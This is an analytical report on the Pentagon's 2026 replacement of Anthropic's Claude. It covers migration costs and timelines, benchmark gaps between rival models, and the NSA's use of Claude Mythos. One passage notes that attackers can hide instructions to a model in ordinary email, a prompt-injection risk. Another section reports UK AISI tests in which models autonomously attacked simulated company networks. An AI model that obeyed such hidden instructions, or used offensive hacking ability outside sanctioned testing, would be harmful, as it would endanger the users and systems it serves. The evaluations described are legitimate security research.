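In January 2026, after the raid on Maduro, the Pentagon's leaders noticed how much they depended on Claude. Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid, a question Anthropic called routine. It made Michael worry about losing the software in the next such fight, and he went to Hegseth. On a podcast, Michael called it a "whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

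The leaders now knew that they had no ready alternative, but they did not know how widely their own staff used Claude. Defense One reported that in late February the Pentagon was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. When the president gave the Pentagon six months to stop using them, it had to find out where Claude was in use and which models could replace it.

### The cloud that favoured Claude

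Claude reached the classified networks first partly because Amazon Web Services, Anthropic's main cloud provider, supplies the largest part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's shared arrangement for renting computing power. A defence official told Defense One that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy there. Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Google runs Gemini in its own cloud and trains it on chips it designed. xAI had partnered with Oracle, and OpenAI mainly with Microsoft.

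Any suitable chip can in principle run any model, but engineers write and tune software for one family of chips to do the model's calculations, and they have to redo and retest much of it for another. A developer can bring the machines it prefers into an ordinary data centre, but on a secret network it has to use the ones already there.

OpenAI cleared this obstacle quickly. It had announced a partnership with Amazon shortly before the dispute came to a head, and by mid-March US agencies could buy its models through Amazon's cloud for both classified and unclassified work, as heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported. This was lucky for the Pentagon, because the most obvious replacement would probably have taken longer to arrive if OpenAI had still worked only with Microsoft.

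According to Michael, Anthropic was also "deeply embedded" in the department because other AI companies had been less aggressive in courting large organisations and sending engineers to work alongside the customer. Those engineers help a customer's staff fit the model into their daily work, all of which has to be redone for the next model.

### From installation to daily use

Installing a different model is the quick part of replacing Claude. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called it simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir (Mathews, 2026), so Palantir had a commercial reason to reassure customers that its products did not depend on Anthropic. The claim is still plausible, because software such as Maven exchanges text with whichever model it uses, and a programmer can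 redirect the requests by changing an address and some settings.

A new model has to pass accreditation before anyone can use it on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even Microsoft Office takes many months to install. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in a March report in Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

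People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models and work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. Models differ in how much text they accept at once and in how well they read tables, scans or images, so operators may need to split up or relabel reports that one model handles well before another can use them.

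The prompts, or written instructions for the model, come next. In a product such as Maven, they can be long. Programmers adjust them by trial and error until one model gives the result they want. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, for example by adding a paragraph of explanation where the next program is designed to take only a list of names.

The Pentagon saw this when it gave several models the same prompts in a trial that began in March. A senior defence official said in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) that the models responded differently, and that varying the prompts for each model helped to get the best results. A team that reused its old prompts would therefore have underrated the new model. The official gave no figures, so how much varying the prompts helped is unknown.

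Prompts matter more in workflows, which are series of automated tasks where each step uses the result of the one before. In an invented example, a workflow has ten steps and Claude gets each one right 99% of the time, so the workflow succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10). If a replacement gets each step right 97% of the time, the workflow succeeds only about 74% of the time. A team could therefore judge a new model to be almost as good as Claude in conversation but much worse in a workflow.

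Two people familiar with the matter said in the Air Force Times report that developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Removing Claude would leave the existing code in place, but developers would have to repair it without Claude Code.

Agents can be harder to move than workflows, because an agent chooses its own next step and so depends on how the model tends to act as well as on what it answers. Pentagon developers complained that if they switched models, they would lose the agents they had created to sift through vast amounts of data. Kahn, however, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of existing software in certain places, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Both accounts can be right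 if only a few teams had built agents, in which case most users would have had much less to rebuild than those developers.

Someone also has to check that the new model works as the military expects. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites a source familiar with Claude's military uses, who said its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports. Summaries are harder to test than code, which either runs or fails, because two good analysts would summarise the same reports differently. The easiest method is to give both models the same reports and compare the results, but the old model must still be running, so this is possible during a phase-out but not after a sudden cut-off.

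Retraining the users may take longest. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months learn which of its answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to a machine, worried that the risk of it would be slightly higher early in the changeover because people would still be watching for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected this to affect the heaviest users most, since they had the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

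Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in the 2026 changeover, and Kahn herself called the added risk slight. But the effect would be easy to miss, because users who overlook a new kind of error do not know they have done so and may report being happy with the new model.

### Finding every use of Claude

The Pentagon also had to remove Claude wherever it was already in use, including in its contractors' defence work. On 6 March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units and contractors 180 days to do so. She told officials to begin with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Starting with these systems makes sense if Claude was dangerous. Otherwise, the Pentagon was changing the systems where a mistake would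 do the most harm when its staff had the least experience with the replacements.

Davies allowed units to ask to keep Claude for longer if the work was mission-critical, directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. A unit also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk, and only Davies could approve the request. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who specialises in government contracts, expected a flurry of requests.

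Turner also thought that most vendors would find it hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends text to Claude. He gave the example of open-source code that originally came from Anthropic.

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April Davies signed a second memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Judge Lin had issued her preliminary order against that designation a week before the second memo, which probably explains the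 new wording and the later date.

Orders then passed slowly down to contractors. The Air Force took seven weeks after the second memo to issue its own, which was less than a page long. Seven weeks later, on 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors, giving them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had heard from the laboratory earlier.

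The Marine Corps decided faster. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, the director of the Corps' Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. But deciding not to use a model is much easier than replacing it, and it is unclear how much the Corps had used Claude in Maven before.

### What people forecast and what happened

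Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Michael said in mid-March that he was "pretty confident" of finishing the switch within the six months, because the leading models were proving largely interchangeable and the workflows were very similar. He expected minimal disruption. Others expected the change to take much longer.

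| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute, 26 February (Defense One) | Three months or longer before the classified networks again have such a powerful tool | Roughly right: about two-thirds of the transition was complete in June |
| The same people | Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | Claude was gone in just over seven months, but no published test compares the capability |
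| A defence official, same report | More frontier models widely available on GenAI.mil before summer | Late: ChatGPT and Grok arrived at the end of August |
| Hegseth, 27 February (Fortune) | Six months, with a seamless transition | Over five weeks late at most |
| Stanley, mid-March (Bloomberg Government) | More than a month before work in the Iran campaign could start to move | Compatible with the later figures |
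| Michael, mid-March (Breaking Defense) | Within six months, with minimal disruption | Slightly late; users and officials disagree about the disruption |
| Saunders, March (Air Force Times) | 12 to 18 months to certify a system that replaces an existing one | Too long for this case |

The evidence for the outcomes comes from a few statements. In June, Michael said the Pentagon had completed roughly two-thirds of the transition, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he said it was about 90% complete. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The South Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed the Pentagon's explanation that the transition was delayed because Claude was built into several systems. The Pentagon therefore finished at most six days after the revised deadline of 29 September, and at most 39 days after the original one.

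The two longest forecasts were wrong about the date, probably because they assumed ordinary procedures. Saunders was describing the certification of a whole new system, but the Pentagon was replacing one component of Maven, which it had already approved. The change also had the defence secretary's personal attention, which is rare for a software upgrade, and Vincent described the migration as fast-tracked. An approval that normally takes a year can go faster when senior officials want it, either because they move it to the front of the queue or because reviewers check less. The Pentagon has not said which happened.

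The GenAI.mil forecast may be the most useful, although it covered only unclassified work. Adding two more models to the platform should have been one of the easier jobs, but it still ran more than two months past the start of summer. The official who made the forecast had no obvious reason to be pessimistic. Delays in government software are common even when no one resists the change.

Progress also slowed. The Pentagon moved about two-thirds in the first three to four months, but only about 23 percentage points more over the next ten to fourteen weeks. The slowdown would make sense if units moved the easiest systems first, although Davies had told them to begin with the critical ones. But the June and September figures may not measure the same thing. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests to the model, and each would give a different percentage.

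He was more specific about Maven, saying in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In late May, The Star reported that the military was still relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran. If both are right, the switch in Maven came in early or mid-summer, three to five months after the order. Palantir would then have replaced Claude in the system where it mattered most well before other parts of the Pentagon stopped using it.

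### What the users lost

Some people lost Claude long before a replacement was ready. By March, staff were in some cases doing tasks they had previously given Claude, such as searching large data sets for information, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel, an official said in the Air Force Times report. The deadline was still months away, but orders to stop were already filtering down, and staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

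For staff who stopped using Claude early, the phase-out worked like a sudden cut-off. A phase-out avoids most of the lost time only if everyone can keep using the old model until the new one works. Pentagon staff had little reason to keep using it, because they risked losing their jobs if caught with a banned product, while stopping early only made them somewhat less productive. The Pentagon could have reduced the loss by telling each unit to stop on the day its replacement passed its tests.

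Developers were unhappy about losing Claude Code, which several people said was widely used to write software. Michael said in March that Claude was "particularly" good at coding. Because he wanted to get rid of it, his praise is better evidence of a real loss than the developers' complaints. Another senior official acknowledged the developers' frustration but said they should not rely on a single tool.

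One IT contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. He called Claude the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Contractors like him had an interest in the outcome, because the order wasted work they had done, though some would also be paid to redo it. They spoke anonymously. Because they spoke in the first weeks, when the old tools were being removed and few of the new ones had arrived, their testimony is good evidence about the start of the changeover but poor evidence about the autumn.

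A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were deliberately delaying, or "slow-rolling," the replacement because they were using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving quickly to another model and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

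How much an agency gained by waiting to replace Claude depended on whether it was civilian or part of the Pentagon. The court order that suspended the president's ban in March applied to civilian agencies, so one that had waited could have kept Claude without interruption. A Pentagon office that waited still had to do the full replacement, with less time left. But it kept a working model in the meantime, so the delay probably saved hours of work.

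### What Michael and Sankar said

In September, Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model, and that they found Grok much faster than either, according to Vincent. He had a strong interest in saying so. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that Michael led the government's side of the fight with Anthropic. He had predicted minimal disruption in March and was still defending the decision in court.

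His comparison may also have favoured the replacements. The Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of a product it was removing, so Maven's users were probably comparing the latest ChatGPT with a Claude that was several months old. They could have preferred ChatGPT and still been worse off than with the latest Claude. But soldiers can only use what is on the network, so if ChatGPT was better than the version of Claude it replaced, the switch left those users no worse off than before.

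Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further, saying on CBS television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said users now choose among models from several developers when they build applications. Few people are better placed to know, since Palantir runs Maven and had to rebuild the parts that depended on Claude.

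Sankar also has more to gain than almost anyone from this answer. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, and a disruption in Maven would have reflected badly on the company. Sankar added that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, and a painful switch at its best-known customer would make that ability harder to sell. In March, though, the chief executive, Alex Karp, had said that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other models in future, as Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported.

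Still, one of Sankar's figures makes his claim more believable. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. This comparison covers all of Maven, including a great deal of software that is not a language model, and it comes from the company that sells Maven. But if AI saves anything like that much work, commanders would have noticed immediately when it stopped in the middle of a campaign. No such stoppage has come to light, most likely because Maven kept Claude until a replacement was running, as the six-month phase-out allowed.

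The users and the executives can therefore both be mostly right, because "operational impact" is a narrow phrase. An analyst can spend an afternoon on a spreadsheet search that Claude could have done in minutes without any operation failing. The complaints also came mainly from developers and office staff in March, while the reassurances were about Maven in the autumn. Neither side's account rules out a modest loss of quality in the intelligence summaries that commanders now read, and only a direct comparison between the models could detect one.

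### The trial with 25 heavy users

In early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon started testing models from OpenAI, Google and others with 25 "power users", people in five regional commands who already relied heavily on its AI tools. A senior official said the aim was to find out which models best supported military operations. The Pentagon might then use different models for different situations.

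The official said that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, but that the Pentagon had met less resistance to trying other models than it had feared. This suggests that heavy users were less attached to Claude than the IT contractor's remarks imply. It does not show that the other models were as good, because people can be willing to try a new tool, and even like it, without doing better work with it. Kahn's point about unfamiliar mistakes applies especially to the first months.

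The trial ran on a platform separate from Maven, so it could not test the workflows and data connections where a new model was most likely to cause trouble. The Star did not name Claude among the models tested. If Claude was not tested, the trial had no baseline for measuring what the Pentagon lost by replacing it.

Twenty-five people is a small group for comparing models. If each person voted for one of two equally popular models, a split of 15 to 10 or wider would occur by chance about 42% of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only at a split of 18 to 7 or wider, which would occur about 4% of the time. The trial could detect much smaller differences if each user instead graded hundreds of answers without knowing which model had written them. The official did not describe the method and declined to share any measurements or interim rankings, though he said that the Pentagon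 might consider publishing the final evaluation.

The Pentagon has published no comparison of Claude with its replacements on military work, no count of the systems it moved, and no figure for what the changeover cost. A comparison would show whether the users Michael described as happy also got more accurate results. A count of systems is needed to interpret his 90% figure. A cost figure would test Saunders's view that replacing the models was substantially expensive, both in money and in lost productivity.

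Even a full bill would not show the cost of replacing Claude alone, because the Pentagon was also trying to end its reliance on a single model. In May Michael promised that it would "never again" be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle, said in the same report that defence officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers and were asking cloud companies to make their services easier to connect. Oracle sells cloud services, so it stood to gain from the plan, but Michael's own description was similar. Approving four models and building software that can switch between them costs more than replacing one model with another. By Michael's reasoning, the Pentagon should have paid for most of that even if it had never quarrelled with Anthropic.

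## How far rival models trail the best one

Michael argued for having several suppliers because, in his view, the leading company keeps changing. This can be checked against published test scores, at least for the model versions that companies sell to the public.

### How an index combines many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to every model and mark the same way. Each benchmark covers only one kind of work, so testers often combine several into an index. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index averages nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general questions).

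In one of the coding benchmarks, a model changes the code of real open-source projects, and it scores zero on a task if the change fails any essential check. In AA-Briefcase, models work through simulated business projects with thousands of files. Other AI models mark the results and compare them in pairs, which produces a rating like those in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model rated 1,700 gets 60%, which adds 9 points to its index score because AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the index.

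The research group Epoch AI uses a different method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would favour those that took the easy ones. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the solution comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. A statistical program estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope a for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The expected score is:

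1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 164 should score about 60%, and one with an ability of 166 about 65%.

### From points to months

A government planning to replace a model needs to know the capability lag, which is the time a rival takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. A gap in points is of little use for planning the replacement.

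One way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in scores by the usual pace of progress. Epoch AI sets its scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 150 points. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. The best score had risen 16 points in 13 months, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, Claude was less than two months behind.

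This method assumes that every point is worth the same. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that with a comparison to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Zhu (2026) ran into a related problem in *The Price of Intelligence*. When he removed benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into the models' training, the order of the models hardly changed, but the distances between them changed enough to move his estimate of the yearly fall in AI prices by two-thirds.

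The other way to measure the lag is to time how long a rival takes to catch up, which requires only the order of the scores. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Astra at 53 points by 30 September, four weeks later. But in version 5 of the index, which has new and harder tests, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. By that measure Google took eight weeks to catch up, with the release of Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Both models went to selected users first, so other customers had to wait longer.

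The choice of tests thus doubled the lag, though it was short either way. Astra's score went from 61 to 53 to 57 in under two months because Artificial Analysis kept changing the tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, warns about these changes when comparing scores from different versions of the tests.

### Who led in 2026

Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the day of its release with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led for less than three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 65 points by mid-November. GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Google's newest model third with 61. Meta's Muse Wonder had 44.

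Google's leading model in February, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30 on the tests that Argon took in September. That was 23 points below Argon, a difference of about three points a month. At that pace, GPT-6.2 Astra was a month behind Fable 5.2, and Muse Wonder was six or seven months behind. Open-weight models trailed by more than most of the closed ones.

The Pentagon needs to know how much capability it loses by using every model except Claude. The table compares the best Claude model with a leading rival on seven dates. Scores can't be compared across rows because the tests changed during the year.

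| Date in 2026 | Best Claude model | Leading rival | Points missed without Claude |
|---|---|---|---:|
| January | Opus 4.5 (49) | GPT-5.2 (50) | 0 |
| February | Opus 4.6 (53) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (57) | 0 |
| April | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (both tied with Claude) | 0 |
| 3 September | Fable 5.1 (66) | GPT-6 Astra (61) | 5 |
| 27 October | Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1 |
| 28 October | Opus 5.5 (58) | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | 0 |
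| 18 November | Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | 3 |

The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and the February scores come from its *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) describes the three-way tie in April, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the gap in September. Claude was not in first place in February, the month the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. That month, an official told Axios that rivals were "just behind" Claude in specialised government applications, which the index does not cover.

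First place passed from OpenAI to Google in February, to Anthropic by August, back to Google in October and back to Anthropic in November. The lead therefore changed companies at least four times in eleven months, about once every two or three months. Michael exaggerated when he said "every month, maybe every week", but not by enough to undermine his argument. Which model leads also depends on who is measuring. In September, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis put Astra five points behind.

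Google's changing rank over the year is the best evidence for having several suppliers. The company led in February, tied for the lead in April and then released no new flagship for months. Its chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it had not arrived by early September, when Google's best model ranked tenth on the index (Fortune, 2026). Eight weeks later, Google was first again. If the Pentagon had relied on Gemini alone, it would have spent the summer with a model that several rivals had overtaken, even without a dispute with Google. Being forced to switch in August might have given the Pentagon a better model.

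On this evidence, losing Claude set a customer back by less than two months of general progress, even at the widest gap in the table. But the record covers only one year, and only three companies reached first place in that time. A government that lost access to two of them would depend entirely on the third, whose models might be trailing the best one, as Google's were that summer.

### What an average hides

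A government uses a model for specific tasks, not for an average of all tasks. On 27 October, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 led three and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a fourth, while models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led the rest. Muse Wonder was far down the overall table, but its AA-Briefcase rating was better than Carbon's had been when Carbon took first place.

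Claude was not far ahead on any of the tests, so such differences matter less than they would if it had been. Without Anthropic's models, the best score on the open-source coding benchmark would have fallen from 46% to 42%, and on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, from 68% to 64%. An index can still miss an outstanding skill that it does not test, such as the hacking ability of Claude Mythos.

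The leading models differ much more in how they behave when they do not know something. AA-Omniscience is a set of 3,000 factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. It calls this the hallucination rate, though it is easier to think of as a guessing rate. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' October results and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

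| Model | Index score | Rate of guessing |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

The rate of guessing counts for only 5% of the index score, so the difference between 59% and 4% changes the score by less than three points.

The rate alone can mislead because it leaves out how often a model is right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the two figures together show how often each model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Out of 100 questions, Opus 5.5 answers about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly, and declines the rest. Carbon answers 58 correctly and 5 wrongly, and Argon 48 correctly and 2 wrongly. So about 21% of the answers Opus gives are wrong, compared with 7% for Carbon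 and 4% for Argon.

An analyst who has time to check every answer might prefer Opus, because it answers more questions correctly. A watch officer who must act within minutes would probably be better off with a Gemini model, which more often declines to answer instead of guessing. At the Pentagon, replacing Claude with ChatGPT probably had little effect on how often the model guesses, while replacing it with Gemini could have made guessing much less frequent. The Pentagon's copies may be older than the models in the table, so their rates may differ.

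AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, but much of the Pentagon's use of Claude was summarising reports that the user supplied. The closest test of that in the index is GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents and counts an answer only if it meets every criterion for the task. Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of Meta's model, led in October with 33%, and Gemini 4 Neon reached about the same in November. The best models fail about two-thirds of the tasks, which is a bigger problem for an intelligence agency than the five-point gap between Neon and Carbon.

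None of the nine benchmarks consists of defence or intelligence tasks. Military reports contain abbreviations, fragments and deliberate deception that business documents mostly lack, and a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

### Whether the model is what limits the user

Customers can choose how much computation a model spends on a task, a setting called effort. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder. A secret network has a fixed number of approved machines, so an agency may have to choose between running the best model at low effort and a cheaper one at high effort.

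At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task in the index, compared with 21 minutes and $6.44 for Neon. Few officers in an operations centre would wait twice as long for a slightly better answer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, wrote that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, only for difficult, complex or long tasks. A government therefore loses little by using the second-best or third-best model if it mostly drafts memos, but loses more if it gives its models long projects.

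The software around the model limits many officials more than the model itself does. One of them told Vincent about doing four hours' work in 20 minutes with Claude at home.

The official's first complaint was that GenAI.mil had no API, an interface that lets a program send text to a model and use the reply. A short script can use an API to run 200 forms through the model and put the results in a spreadsheet. Without one, someone has to paste each form into a chat window and copy out each answer.

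The official also could not build agents. Without them, the user has to open each file, run each calculation and report any error back to the model. Some parts of the military may have been further ahead. A photograph with Vincent's article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, seven weeks before the official spoke.

The last complaint was that the model could not see the official's inbox. Much office work arrives by email, and if the model cannot read earlier messages, the user has to find and paste them or explain what they said. Caution makes sense because an attacker can hide instructions to the model in an ordinary-looking message. According to Huxiu, Google said that such attacks never succeeded in its tests of Carbon, so newer models may make this limit easier to lift.

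By a rough calculation, a better model could do little about these limits. Suppose the task needs 20 minutes of work with a model on either system, and the official spends the other 220 minutes copying, searching and doing steps by hand. Even a perfect model in the same chat window would then save at most 20 of the 240 minutes, or about 8%. It would save more if some of the 220 minutes went on correcting the current model's mistakes.

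Skill is another limit, because someone who has never tried to use a model for a task loses nothing when the model changes. A second official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn.

All of this concerns GenAI.mil. A weaker model would be more noticeable in Maven, because its users do not have to paste reports into a chat window.

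The age of an agency's model can matter more than which company made it. An agency that installed Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, when it led the index, would have been 23 points behind Argon by the end of September if it had kept that version. Michael did not name the versions of ChatGPT that Maven's users had. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil at the end of August, days before Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra, so users there presumably started with an older model than the public could soon buy.

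Slow approval affects every supplier's models, and it continues to do so after a withdrawn model has been replaced. Models improve by about three points a month, so approving each new version two months sooner would gain the Pentagon about six points. That is more than it lost on any of the seven dates by not having Claude.

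## The NSA and Claude Mythos: when no rival model is as good

In April 2026, Claude Mythos gave Anthropic a clear lead in AI hacking ability, and the NSA, an agency inside the Defense Department, wanted the model. The index on which Claude and its rivals stayed close through 2026 doesn't reflect this lead because it doesn't measure hacking.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most secret networks. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, even though the department had blacklisted Anthropic weeks earlier. The report relied on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that other parts of the department were also using the model. The department was still arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

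Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. But other news organisations later reported the same thing from their own sources, and a senator referred to it at a public hearing. It is therefore fairly certain that the NSA used Mythos, although much less is known about what it used the model for.

### What Mythos could do

Most software contains mistakes that could let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. Defenders want to find these flaws first so they can fix them. A spy agency may also want to find flaws in other countries' systems. Mythos Preview was unusually good at this work. TechSpot credits it with finding thousands of flaws in real software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser.

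Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because attackers could have used it to find weaknesses in computer systems. It gave access to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. One of Axios's sources said the NSA was among those not named. Most of the organisations used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Need alone did not decide who got access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, helps protect banks and power plants but still had no access on 21 April, according to Axios's *Scoop* (2026).

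The best public evidence of Mythos's ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", and had models attack it. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of a set of shorter, expert-level exercises that no model could do before April 2025.

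The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, the kind the NSA protects and presumably most wants to enter.

### How long Anthropic was alone

Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. OpenAI needed 23 days, counting from the announcement of Mythos to AISI's announcement of GPT-5.5's results on 30 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts and had beaten Mythos on a range of the shorter exercises. Mythos had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is practically the same result given so few attempts.

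Anthropic then moved ahead again with a newer version of the same model.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July | Best two publicly released closed models | 6 and 7 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 |

The gap in the May figures, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, could be chance, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence that Anthropic had regained the lead. The newer Mythos completed the attack on that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

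By July, finishing the first attack was no longer rare. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had done it, but does not name them. The date of the first match is firm, but this count does not prove that a competitor had caught up with the newer Mythos by July, because one of the four may have been Fable 5, which Anthropic built from the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

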